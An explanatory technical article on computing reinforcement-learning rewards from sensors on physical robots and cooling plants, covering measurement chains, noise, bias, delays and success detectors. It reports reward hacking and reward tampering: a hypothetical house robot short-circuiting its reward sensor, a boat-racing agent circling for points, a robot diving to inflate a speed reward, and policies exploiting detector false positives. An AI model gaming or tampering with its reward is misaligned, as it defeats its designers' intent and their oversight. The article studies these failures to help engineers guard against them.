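# Measuring reward from sensors when reinforcement learning runs on physical robots and plants

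## Why a physical system has to measure its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make later rewards higher. Its best-known successes came in board games and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveys its spread to four-legged robots, racing drones and robot arms. In a game, the program that runs the game also keeps the score, which can serve as the reward. A robot arm or a cooling plant has no built-in score, so its engineers have to calculate the reward from the readings of cameras, thermometers and meters. Those readings can be wrong, in which case the controller learns from incorrect rewards.

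### The parts of a learning problem

The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, and each thing it does is an *action*. The *state* is the physical situation at a given moment, including the arm's position, how far each drawer is open, and the water temperature. A policy on real equipment usually has only sensor readings that reflect part of the state, though many papers call those readings "the state" as well. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting condition to a stopping point, and a *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy on the task. The *reward* is the number that rates what happened, and it may arrive after every action or only at the end of the episode.

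Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The algorithm tries variations in behaviour and makes the ones that scored well more likely. Unless the designers also supply demonstrations, the reward is the algorithm's only information about what they want.

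In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, a task that will serve as an example throughout. The policy makes 75 decisions per episode, and one training run takes 5,040 episodes. One of their rewards is the drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a drawer that ends 27 mm open earns 0.5 and anything past 54 mm earns 1.

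Computing the reward for opening a drawer is trivial in a simulator, because the simulator must store the drawer's position to draw the scene and work out the contacts. The reward code looks up that number. The success test in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) checks only whether the drawer joint's value exceeds 0.1 and the gripper is open.

A real cabinet has no such variable. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, say that people usually either build a vision system for the task or add sensors to the surroundings. Earlier groups had pointed thermal cameras at liquids, tracked objects with motion capture, and attached accelerometers to doors. Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, put red tape on the second drawer in a plastic stack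 and aimed an extra camera at it. The arm receives its reward only when software detects from that camera that the taped drawer is fully open.

### The measurement chain

A *measurement chain* connects what happened to the drawer to the number that reaches the algorithm. A sensor measures a physical quantity, an estimate is computed from the sensor's output, and a formula converts the estimate into the reward. Each step can introduce errors.

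For the drawer, the physical quantity is the distance the named drawer has travelled. The camera can track only the tape, so the measurement fails if the tape peels off or slips. The gripper can also block the camera's view of the tape just as the drawer opens. Software then has to estimate from the pixels which drawer moved and how far. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested this step in simulation with Robometer, a *reward model*, meaning a trained model that scores video of a robot against a written instruction. Rollouts that opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one averaged 0.61, compared with 0.64 for real successes and 0.32 for all rollouts. Robometer could detect that a drawer had opened, but not reliably whether it was the one named in the instruction.

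The reward formula is applied last, and it is often a cutoff. In *PAKT* (2026), which covers insertion and assembly tasks, the reward is 1 when a classifier fed by wrist cameras gives a score above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. A cutoff set too low would reward the robot for a drawer that is still half shut.

The other running example is a chiller plant, the set of machines that cools the water circulating through a large building. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a learned policy to control two plants, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the policy takes in 50 sensor measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. Because this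 reward alone would favour a plant that cooled nothing, the engineers added limits on 24 sensor readings, so temperatures and flows have to be measured as well as energy. Over three-month trials the policy used about 9% and 13% less energy than the rule-based controllers it replaced on alternate days.

The chain has the same links here, with different faults:

- **Physical quantity.** Two thermometers close together in the pipework can disagree even when both are perfectly calibrated, because they sit in slightly different water.
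- **Sensor.** The engineers found sensors stuck on one value, sensors whose readings jumped, and sensors that gave physically impossible values.
- **Estimate.** When a reading is missing from the current five-minute window, the control system fills a short gap with an earlier one, and a stale value then stands in for the present.
- **Formula.** Some sensors reported in different units from the constants in the limits. A better thermometer does nothing about that.

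### True reward and observed reward

The *true reward* is the reward the designers would assign if they knew what physically happened. The *observed reward* is the number the learning algorithm receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, write the true reward with a dot, ṙ, and the observed reward with a hat, r̂, and the sections that follow keep those symbols. They connect the two by a function:

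r̂ = C_s(ṙ)

Here C_s is the measurement chain's effect on the reward in state s. The subscript matters because this effect can differ between states. Adding 0.1 to every reward would not change which policy is best, provided all episodes had the same length. But if the chain adds 0.9 in only a few states, a policy can raise r̂ by going to those states, regardless of what happens to ṙ.

An agent cannot tell from the observed reward alone whether it matches the true reward. Suppose the true reward in one situation is ṙ, between 0 and 1, and in a second situation it is 1 − ṙ, but the measurement chain inverts it so that the observed rewards are the same in both. No amount of training data can distinguish the two, yet good behaviour in one is bad behaviour in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that, without some assumption about the errors, every policy's worst-case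 loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy. This result concerns worst cases, and real instruments rarely invert the reward in this way. Still, it shows that evidence that the reward is measured correctly has to come from outside the reward data, for example from a second instrument or from states in which engineers have checked the reading.

Everitt and colleagues count any gap between the true reward ṙ and the observed reward r̂ as corruption. For engineering, it helps to separate two kinds of error. A *measurement error* occurs when the sensor misreads the quantity the designer meant to reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In a *specification error*, the reading is correct but the designer chose the wrong quantity to reward. Dario Amodei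 and Jack Clark reported in 2016 that an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The game counted the hits correctly, but hits were a poor proxy for racing. Waterproofing the sensor would fix the house robot's problem, but more accurate measurement would not fix the boat agent's.

*Reward hacking* means gaining observed reward through either kind of flaw without doing the intended task. It is called *reward tampering* when the policy gains that reward by changing the sensor or the channel that carries the signal.

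### Words for errors

Averaging many readings reduces *noise*, which is random error around the right value, but not *bias*, which is a constant error in one direction. At one chiller plant, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the master thermometer on the supply line. The limit on the supply water was 45°F, and the policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to 45°F. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues present this as a sensible correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which it was if the master thermometer was accurate. If the chiller's thermometer was the accurate one, the policy sent out water 2°F above the limit, and the recorded readings would be the same in either case.

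*Drift* is bias that changes over time. The international vocabulary of measurement, in JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, lists instrumental bias and instrumental drift as separate terms. According to ISOBudgets' *How to Calculate Drift Uncertainty*, the vocabulary defines drift as a continuous or incremental change in what an instrument indicates, caused by changes in the instrument. In a plant, a reading can also change because the equipment being measured has changed. Scale and dirt build up inside a chiller over months or years and lower its efficiency, which a cleaning restores at once. The energy reading rises slowly and then drops, even though the meter is accurate throughout. The plant's thermometers showed a similar pattern because of drift, wandering slowly and then jumping when someone recalibrated them, although the water had not changed.

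Many robot tasks are judged only as a success or a failure, and the judgment can be a *false positive*, which counts a failure as a success, or a *false negative*, which counts a success as a failure. The training recipe in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) marks an episode as a success when the model's success probability passes 0.6. When Luo, Xu and colleagues applied that test to simulated drawer rollouts, it accepted 89% of the rollouts that failed by opening the wrong drawer but only 73% of the real successes. Singh and colleagues point out that training moves a policy toward states that score highly, so the policy ends up exploiting false positives rather than false negatives.

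### When the hardware has to supply the reward

Some robots never need a measured reward for training. Tang and colleagues describe walking policies for four-legged robots that engineers trained in simulation, where the simulator supplied every reward, and then ran on the physical robots without further learning.

That route isn't available when learning or fine-tuning happens on the hardware. The chiller engineers had no accurate simulator of their plants, so they retrained the policy's prediction model daily on data from the plant itself, which produced about 300 samples a day. A robot arm gathers samples much faster, about 26,000 in three hours on Asayesh and colleagues' insertion task, but each attempt uses many samples, so verdicts on whole attempts can still be scarce. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved existing policies on four real tasks, including opening a drawer,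 with budgets of 30, 60 and 90 rollouts. At 30 rollouts, one false verdict affects more than 3% of the data.

Sorting recorded data also requires a measured reward, even if no robot moves during the scoring. In *TOPReward* (2026), a vision-language model scores recordings of a robot arm, and a new policy then imitates the recordings in proportion to their scores. When the task was to place a toy car in a box, this policy earned 3 points over 10 trials and plain imitation earned 2, a difference too small to be reliable. The recordings can be scored only from what the sensors captured at the time, because nobody can go back and take new measurements.

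A policy that learned in simulation also has to be checked on the physical system. Luo, Xu and colleagues built a full-scale copy of their simulated cabinet for a Franka arm. Their starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated episodes and 10.8% of 120 real trials. After training on the simulator's reward, it succeeded about 31% of the time in simulation and 20.0% on the robot. Part of that gap may come from the different success thresholds, which were 54 mm in the simulator and 60 mm on the real cabinet. The researchers could see the size of the shortfall only because they judged success on the physical drawer.

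### Three needs for learning outside the laboratory

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a robot would need in order to keep learning in an ordinary room. They arrived at three requirements:

- The robot must get its information about the state from its own sensors, such as a camera and joint encoders.
- It must compute its reward from those same sensors.
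- It must learn without a person, or a purpose-built device, restoring the scene between attempts.

Laboratories had mostly used extra equipment to locate objects, supply the reward and reset the task. Zhu and colleagues cite, respectively, a motion-capture system, a sensor on a door, and an extra robot that picked up dropped balls. In their own simulated task, where a three-fingered hand moves an object to a target, learning took about 200,000 samples with exact object positions, the true reward and resets. Replacing the true reward with one learned from example images raised that to about 700,000. With camera images instead of exact positions, and no resets, training did not reach the target accuracy under either reward.

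Current systems differ in whether they add sensors to measure reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses success detectors that rely only on the robot's own observation stream. One of them registers a grasp when the gripper is closed and the object stays in view for five consecutive checks. Asayesh and colleagues (2026) still used an extra camera and red adhesive tape, and they closed the drawer by hand after each attempt. A chiller plant already has its own instruments, and nobody resets it because it runs continuously.

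The requirement to take reward from the robot's own sensors serves scale more than accuracy. Zhu and colleagues argue that less added hardware makes setups more alike, so laboratories can share data and train in parallel. But a single sensor fault can then affect both the policy's actions and its reward. If the only camera's images make the upper drawer look like the middle one, the policy reaches for the wrong handle, and the reward computed from the same images may still be high.

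## Choosing sensors and estimating the state

A robot's built-in sensors are cheap and always present, but they measure the robot, and most rewards depend on something else, such as how far a drawer has moved. Engineers can infer this from the built-in sensors if they make an assumption about contact, for instance that the gripper still holds the handle. Otherwise they need to add a sensor or a camera.

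### What each sensor can measure

A joint encoder reads the angle of one joint. Software can calculate where the gripper is from all the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's links, so a task that only involves putting the gripper somewhere needs no other sensors. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) had a UR5 industrial arm move its fingertip to random targets. They computed the reward from the remaining distance d in metres as −d + exp(−100d²), where the second term is a bonus for precision that matters mostly within the last 10 cm.

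Encoders can also measure how far a drawer is open while the gripper holds its handle, because the drawer travels as far as the hand. If the fingers slip off, the computed opening keeps growing as the hand moves, although the drawer has stopped. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box. In one comparison, its reward was the gripper's distance from a goal position. Even perfect position readings would have contained no information about the cloth, and the arm learned to move in a straight line to the goal without draping it.

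Other built-in sensors give partial evidence about objects. A gripper that closes completely is probably empty, and one that stops early probably holds something. The grasping experiments in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) combined the gripper's encoder reading with a comparison of camera images taken with and without the grasp. Every option has a cost and a typical way of failing:

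| Sensor | Measures well | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoders | Joint angles, and so the gripper's position | Built in | Readings look normal when the object slips away |
| Motor current | Rough effort at each joint | Built in | Friction and heat change the current too |
| Inertial unit | Tilt and rate of turn | Built into most walking robots | Speed and position computed from it drift |
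| Gripper width | Whether something is between the fingers | Usually built in | Cannot identify the object, and can miss a thin one |
| Force sensor at the wrist | Contact and load | An extra part on many arms | Zero point drifts, and hard knocks exceed its range |
| Inertial unit on a door or handle | Angle of that door or handle | One per object, with a cable or battery | Works loose from its mounting |
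| Scale | Mass poured or placed | One per location | Counts anything that presses on it, including the gripper |
| Thermal camera | Where a warm liquid is | A special camera and a heated liquid | Contrast fades as the liquid cools |
| Printed marker | Position of the tagged part | A paper tag and a camera | The gripper covers it, or somebody moves the camera |
| Motion capture | Position of marked bodies in one room | Several calibrated cameras | Markers drop out of view, or the robot leaves the room |
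| Ordinary camera | Which object moved, and roughly where | Cheap hardware, but software must interpret the image | Darkness, glare and blocked views |

A sensor on the object removes the need for the contact assumption. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024), the researchers attached ArUco tags, printed black-and-white squares that software can locate in a camera image, to a real drawer and a real door. They judged success by each tag's position relative to the camera. This saved them from calibrating the camera against the robot, but a knock to the camera would shift every reading by the same amount and might cause a half-open drawer to be counted as a success.

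Added sensors are expensive mostly because, as Singh points out, each new task needs its own instrumentation. Motion capture, in which fixed cameras track markers on a moving body, can serve many tasks but only in one room. It can also get in the robot's way. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a small four-legged robot kept getting tangled in its power, communication and motion-capture cables, so the researchers had to hang them overhead.

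An ordinary camera needs no change to the scene, but its images depend on conditions that people often don't think of as part of the experiment. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* describes round-the-clock data collection in which the ceiling lights switched themselves off for part of the night, making the images so dark that they spoiled the data. The cameras were working normally, so the team found the problem only by looking at samples of the recorded images.

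### Sensors that only training needs

Once training stops, the policy chooses actions from its observations alone, so nobody has to compute a reward. The reward can therefore come from an expensive laboratory sensor that the deployed system doesn't have.

*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an early example, rewarded a Minitaur, a four-legged robot of about 7 kg, for the distance it covered in each control step, as measured by a motion-capture system. The policy received only motor angles, the body's roll and pitch, and how fast those two were changing, so the robot could walk where there was no motion capture. The researchers left out the compass direction because that reading drifted quickly. After two hours of training, or 160,000 control steps, the robot walked at 0.32 m/s. It also managed a slope, wooden blocks and steps that it had never met in training.

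This separation no longer holds if the policy also takes the same reading as an input. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016), a comparison method for opening doors used an inertial sensor in the door handle to compute the reward and to give the controller feedback. That controller would need a sensor in the handle of every door. The policy for the tagged drawer has the same limitation, because the tag's position is one of its inputs. A solution that Tang and colleagues describe as common for walking robots is to train a first policy with information that only the simulator has, such as the exact terrain, and then train a second policy to imitate it using realistic sensors.

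If a robot is to keep learning outside the laboratory, its reward must be measurable there. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, first tracked their robot indoors with an HTC Vive, a virtual-reality tracking system. They also wanted the robot to learn on a lawn and a hiking trail, where the tracker wasn't practical, so they switched to estimating its speed from its own sensors.

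### Combining a prediction with a reading

No common sensor on a legged robot directly measures its speed over the ground, so software has to infer it. This is an example of *state estimation*, and the usual method is a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the speed from one sensor, compares the prediction with a reading from another, and computes a value between the two.

Take a robot that moves along a straight line. The filter stores an estimated speed v̂ and a variance P, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. Many times a second it repeats three steps:

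1. It predicts the new speed by adding the measured acceleration a over the time step Δt, so v⁻ = v̂ + aΔt. Accelerometer noise makes the prediction less certain than the old estimate, so the variance grows to P⁻ = P + Q, where Q is the variance that the noise adds.
2. It computes a weight K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R), where R is the variance of an independent speed reading z. A precise reading has a small R and brings K close to 1.
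3. It corrects the prediction to v̂ = v⁻ + K(z − v⁻) and reduces the variance to P = (1 − K)P⁻.

Suppose the old estimate is 0.40 m/s and the accelerometer reads 1 m/s² for 0.05 s. The prediction is then 0.45 m/s, with a typical error of 0.1 m/s. A second sensor gives 0.30 m/s, with a typical error of 0.2 m/s. The variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so K, the weight on the second sensor, is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The new estimate is 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.42 m/s, and its typical error is about 0.09 m/s, which is smaller than that of either source alone.

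Those figures assume random errors, and a constant error behaves differently. If the accelerometer always reads 0.05 m/s² too high, integrating it without correction gives a speed that is 0.5 m/s too high after ten seconds. With the correction, each cycle adds 0.0025 m/s of error and then removes a fifth of the total, so the error levels off at 0.01 m/s. A constant error in the second sensor, however, carries over in full to the estimate v̂. If z is always 0.1 m/s too low, v̂ gradually becomes 0.1 m/s too low, whatever the value of K.

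### Walking speed from a slipping foot

A walking robot usually supplements its inertial unit with the joint encoders in its legs. While a foot stands still on the ground, the body moves forward as fast as the foot moves backward relative to the body, so the encoders can supply the body's speed. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021), when a foot's contact sensor triggers, the filter assumes that foot has zero velocity and uses the body speed computed from the leg joints to correct the speed from the inertial unit.

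If the foot slides, the speed calculated from the legs is wrong. For example, if a foot moves backward at 0.5 m/s relative to the body but slips backward over the floor at 0.2 m/s, the calculated speed is 0.5 m/s, but the body advances at only 0.3 m/s. Smith and colleagues used a reward that is 1 for any speed between the target v_t and twice the target, and 1 − |v − v_t|/(2v_t) for speeds somewhat below the target. With a target of 0.5 m/s, the slipping gait has a true reward ṙ of 0.8 and, if the filter's estimate matches the leg reading, an observed reward r̂ of 1. A policy that can't yet walk at the target speed could therefore get the full reward by slipping on a smooth floor. The risk is greater when the task is to go as fast as possible, because a reward that simply rises with estimated speed sets no upper limit on the reward from slipping.

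On real robots, researchers have mostly reported the opposite error, underestimates. Smith and colleagues found that their onboard estimate was much less accurate than the virtual-reality tracker and consistently too low. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, found the same bias on a 12 kg quadruped. It had no foot contact sensors, so their filter had to assume that all four feet were always on the ground. A foot swinging forward then looks like the body moving backward, which probably explains the low estimates. Neither group reported a robot that learned to slip for reward. The zero-velocity assumption makes this possible, but how often it happens in practice is unclear.

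A low reading does less harm with this reward because a wide band of speeds earns the full reward. If the estimate is 30% too low, the robot has to walk at about 0.71 m/s before the filter registers 0.5 m/s, but 0.71 m/s still earns a true reward of 1. Both groups' robots learned to walk. Smith and colleagues' needed about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces, and Bohlinger and colleagues' fastest reached 0.85 m/s in an office after about eight minutes of training data.

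In simulation, one of Bohlinger and colleagues' two controllers could learn to walk in any direction with the help of a curriculum, which added new directions once the robot reached 95% of the target speed in the old ones. On the real robot, the speed estimate was too noisy and drifted too much to determine when to add directions, so they dropped the curriculum, and that controller ended up standing still. The speed term of the reward is still 0.5 at zero speed, so standing still was a reasonable strategy when walking risked a fall.

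A speed reward can also be misspecified even when the speed is measured accurately. In their first real-world runs, Smith and colleagues rewarded speed along the robot's own forward axis. The robot learned to dive, because pitching onto its head briefly moved it fast in the direction its head pointed. They fixed this by rewarding only the part of the velocity parallel to the ground.

Bias in the state estimate directly affects a robot's behavior. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), accelerometer error caused a quadruped that was commanded to step in place to drift across the floor. The controller held the estimated speed at zero, so the real speed was equal and opposite to the bias. The researchers cancelled the drift by adding an offset to the estimate. A policy trained with a reward based on a biased speed estimate would learn the same kind of error.

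A speed error also matters more when speed makes up more of the reward. Speed was the main term in the reward that Bohlinger and colleagues used. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, the robot copied a reference motion, and the terms for the body's overall position and velocity carried only a quarter of the weight. The researchers found that the estimated position drifted but remained good enough within one episode.

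Recent projects have looked for other sources of speed:

- In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a 60 kg quadruped computed its reward from an Intel RealSense T265, a camera unit on its front that estimates its own motion. The robot walked steadily after about three minutes, despite what the researchers call imperfect pose estimation.
- *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) put a humanoid on a treadmill, with a robot arm holding it up. A control loop adjusted the belt using the force on the arm and the tilt of the humanoid's torso, and the belt's speed then served as the walking speed. This avoids the foot assumption, but the reward is correct only when the belt has caught up with the walker.
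- *STRIDE* (2026) uses nothing but the inertial unit. It rewards a humanoid for following a commanded pattern of acceleration and then for holding the speed found by integrating its own acceleration. Slipping feet can't directly inflate that number, but drift can. On Bohlinger and colleagues' robot, speed from integration alone was accurate for only a few seconds after calibration.

In *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Raffin (2025) used human ratings instead of a speed measurement. A person watched each trial and rated it from −2 to 2. An optimiser used the ratings to adjust the few parameters that defined a gait, and in simulation the robot walked forward after about 50 trials. Raffin repeated the result five times on a real robot with different raters. A person can give 50 ratings to tune a few parameters, but could not rate each of the 20,000 steps that Smith and colleagues'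 policy needed.

### Noise in a squared-error reward

Noise averages out over many readings, but not if the reward formula squares each reading first. Suppose a camera measures how far the gripper is from the drawer handle, and the reward is minus the square of that distance. Let e be the true distance and n the camera's random error, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The observed reward is

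r̂ = −(e + n)² = −e² − 2en − n²

Over many readings at the same position, the middle term averages to zero because n does. The last term does not, because n² is never negative, and its average is σ². The expected reward is therefore

E[r̂] = −(e² + σ²)

If σ² is the same everywhere, it lowers every reward equally and leaves the ranking of positions unchanged. The trouble starts when some positions are harder to measure than others. Say the gripper can hover 3 cm from the handle, where the camera has a clear view and the noise is 1 cm, or 2 cm away, where the fingers partly block the view and the noise is 3 cm:

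| True distance | Noise (σ) | True reward, −e² | Expected observed reward, −(e² + σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 1 cm | −9 | −10 |
| 2 cm | 3 cm | −4 | −13 |

The closer position is better, but training favours the farther one. More episodes will make the estimates more precise but won't correct the ranking, because −10 and −13 are already the long-run averages.

Formulas other than squaring can also have this problem. With the same distances and normally distributed noise along one line, Mahmood and colleagues' reward of −d + exp(−100d²) would average higher at 3 cm (about 0.88) than at 2 cm (about 0.86). The problem was unlikely to affect their own arm, since encoders locate a fingertip far more precisely than this example assumes.

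Averaging the readings before squaring does help. With two independent readings at each position, the variances halve and the expected rewards become −9.5 and −8.5, which ranks the positions correctly. Multiplying two independent readings together instead of squaring one also works, because the average of (e + n₁)(e + n₂) is exactly e². Both methods need independent errors, which two frames from the same camera don't have if the same finger blocks the view in both.

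The amount of noise can also depend on the policy. Bohlinger and colleagues found that the jerky movements of early policies made the speed estimate less accurate, which was part of the reason they smoothed the motor commands. Under a squared-error reward, a jerky gait would score worse than a smooth one even if both kept the same speed.

### Late, clipped and missing readings

An accurate reading can still reward the wrong action if it arrives late. Smith and colleagues' robot took 20 actions a second, so a reading delayed by 100 ms would be two actions behind. Suppose an arm pulls a drawer open and then releases the handle. If a camera-based reward lags by two steps, the reward for the pull arrives with the release. The pull still gets some credit, because the algorithm adds up later rewards, but so does the release, which didn't help open the drawer. The last two rewards of an attempt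 may be lost or, if the software doesn't clear them, added to the start of the next attempt, where they reward the arm for facing a closed drawer.

Delay also makes the policy's observations stale. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* reports simulated tests of two algorithms, one for walking and one for grasping. Both learned efficiently without delay but failed when the researchers increased the delay. A common remedy is to give the policy its recent observations and actions, so that it can infer which actions have yet to take effect. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Minitaur robot's policy received the last five observations and actions for this reason.

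Sensors and policies often run at different rates, and the reward should cover the duration of the action it evaluates. Mahmood and colleagues had a wheeled robot drive forward as fast as possible, with a new action every 150 ms. Their system read the sensors every 15 ms, and the reward was the sum of the forward-distance values in the last ten readings, which together span one action. With an action every 40 ms, the same sum would have mixed the results of almost four actions.

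Mismatched clocks cause a related error when software combines two sensors. To locate the drawer handle, for example, software might add the handle's position in a wrist camera's image to the wrist's position from the encoders. If the image is 40 ms older than the encoder reading and the arm is approaching at 0.5 m/s, the handle appears 2 cm beyond its real position. The error vanishes when the arm stops, so testing a stationary robot won't reveal it. Timestamping every reading from one shared clock and pairing readings by timestamp removes most of the error.

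*Saturation* happens when a physical quantity exceeds the sensor's range and the reading stays at the limit. A reward that penalises hard contact then gives a firm knock the same penalty as a damaging one. Saturation can also corrupt an estimate long after the event. Suppose a landing slows a walking robot at 60 m/s² for 10 ms, but its accelerometer can only measure up to 40 m/s². The robot loses 0.6 m/s and the sensor records a loss of 0.4 m/s, so the integrated speed is 0.2 m/s too high until another sensor corrects it. If the reward increases with estimated speed, the hard landing receives more reward than it should.

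Tracking systems can lose their target, and the software must then handle the missing readings. For example, a Minitaur walking at 0.32 m/s and taking 50 actions a second might lose motion capture for half a second. If the software repeats the last known position, the robot receives no distance reward for 25 steps. When tracking returns, the position jumps by 16 cm and a single action receives 25 times its normal reward. If the software repeats the last known speed instead, the robot keeps receiving reward even if it has fallen over. Marking the readings as missing and leaving those steps out of training avoids both errors.

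In Raffin's experiments, a tracking system around a treadmill measured how far the robot walked, and an episode ended when the robot fell or reached the edge of the tracked area. Raffin treats only the fall as a failure. At the edge, the algorithm estimates the reward the robot would have earned if it had kept walking. Otherwise, fast gaits would look worse than slow ones, because a fast robot reaches the edge sooner.

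## Deciding whether the task succeeded

An estimate that the drawer is 4 cm open isn't a reward yet. Something still has to decide whether 4 cm is open enough and whether the robot pulled the right drawer. A *success detector* makes that decision. It is a rule or a trained model that takes sensor data and returns success or failure, often by computing a probability and comparing it with a cutoff. Detectors differ in how much work they need from people and in which failures they let through:

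| Method | What people supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on sensor values | A formula and a tolerance for each task | Accepts any state that fits the formula, including an empty gripper in the right place |
| Classifier trained once | About 1,200 labelled examples per task | Accepts kinds of failure that were missing from its examples |
| Classifier that keeps adding the policy's states as failures | Examples of success only | Marks down real successes that look unlike the examples |
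| Classifier that asks for labels | Some examples, then 25 to 75 answers per training run | Rewards a new trick until somebody labels it |
| Person with a button | One verdict per attempt | Late or inconsistent presses, and nobody there at night |
| General reward model | A written instruction | Accepts the wrong object or a near miss |

### Rules on sensor values

To write a rule, an engineer picks a quantity that the sensors can supply, sets a tolerance, and decides when the software should check it. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package for training robot arms on real hardware. In one of its example tasks, the arm inserts a part into a circuit board, and a rule computes the reward from the gripper's position alone. Like computing a drawer's opening from joint encoders, this relies on the grip not slipping. If the part tilts between the fingers and misses its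 holes, the rule can still count a success.

A better rule is to check the result. QT-Opt, a 2018 Google system that learned to grasp objects from a bin, had the arm drop anything it held after each attempt. Software then compared camera images from before and after the drop, and if they differed, the gripper had been holding something. This method needed no human labels, which mattered because the project collected about 580,000 grasps. The comparison could not show which object the arm had picked up, so it would not have worked for a task that required a specific object.

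Software that repeatedly checks noisy readings against a tolerance can count a failure as a success. Suppose a robot must put a cup within 1 cm of a mark but puts it 1.5 cm away, and the camera's reading of that distance has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Each reading has a 16% chance of passing, because an error at least one standard deviation below zero brings it to 1 cm or less.

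If the software takes ten independent readings and any of them can trigger the reward, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 82%. If instead three particular readings in a row must all pass, the chance is 0.16³, or 0.4%. The stricter rule also rejects good attempts, as a cup placed 0.5 cm from the mark shows:

| Rule for accepting | Failure, 1.5 cm away | Success, 0.5 cm away |
|---|---|---|
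| One reading passes | 16% | 84% |
| Any of ten readings passes | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Three required readings all pass | 0.4% | 60% |
| Any three in a row among ten pass | 2.7% | 98% |
| The average of ten readings passes | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Simple programs often follow the second rule even when nobody chose it, because they check the reading at every step and end the attempt at the first reading that passes. Averaging does best in this example, but the cup must stay still for all ten readings.

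These figures assume that errors are independent. If the gripper's shadow shifts the camera's estimate by the same amount in every frame, all five rules accept the failure 16% of the time. Real errors usually fall between these two cases. If the 0.5 cm consists of a 0.4 cm error that stays the same throughout an attempt and a 0.3 cm error that changes with each reading, requiring three passes lets through about 5% of these failures instead of 0.4%, and averaging ten readings lets through 11%. A second camera at a different angle would probably help more than extra frames from the first.

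### Classifiers trained on images

Some outcomes are hard to write as a formula. A person can see at a glance whether a cable sits in its clip, but a rule would need the positions of both and a definition of "in". The usual alternative is to train a neural network to tell success from failure using examples of each.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give concrete figures for this. Their system, HIL-SERL, builds on SERL and adds a person who can take over the arm during training to correct it. For each task they built a detector as follows:

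1. They chose cameras that show the outcome, cropped the images to the relevant area, and shrank them to 128 × 128 pixels.
2. They operated the robot by hand and recorded about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. This took around five minutes.
3. They trained a classifier to separate the two groups. The policy receives a positive reward when the classifier detects completion and zero otherwise.
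4. Where the classifier produced false positives or false negatives, they recorded more examples and added them.

The classifiers generally got more than 95% of the evaluation examples right, but a classifier that always predicted "failure" would score 83%, because there were five failures for every success. The 1,200 examples come from only about ten demonstrations of ten seconds each, so many of them are nearly identical. An evaluation set recorded in the same session would also be easier to classify than the examples the policy later produces.

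A classifier that really is 95% accurate can still reward too many failures when successes are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 early attempts succeed, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures. It accepts about 48 of the successes and about 48 of the 950 failures, so half of the rewards go to failed attempts.

The policies in HIL-SERL nevertheless reached 100% success on every task, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, most of them after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The classifiers were evidently good enough for these runs, but people also guided the training. Runs usually started from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and on most tasks an operator corrected the arm when it got stuck. Demonstrations and corrections both keep the policy close to states that resemble the classifier's training examples, so the policy is less likely to produce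 an image that the classifier wrongly labels as a success.

Image resolution also limits what such a detector can check. If the cropped image covers 25 cm of the scene, one pixel covers about 2 mm. That is fine enough to check whether a drawer has opened the required 54 mm, but a connector half a millimetre short of fully seated may look finished.

### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

Singh and colleagues and SERL both use the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward:

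r(s) = log p(success | s)

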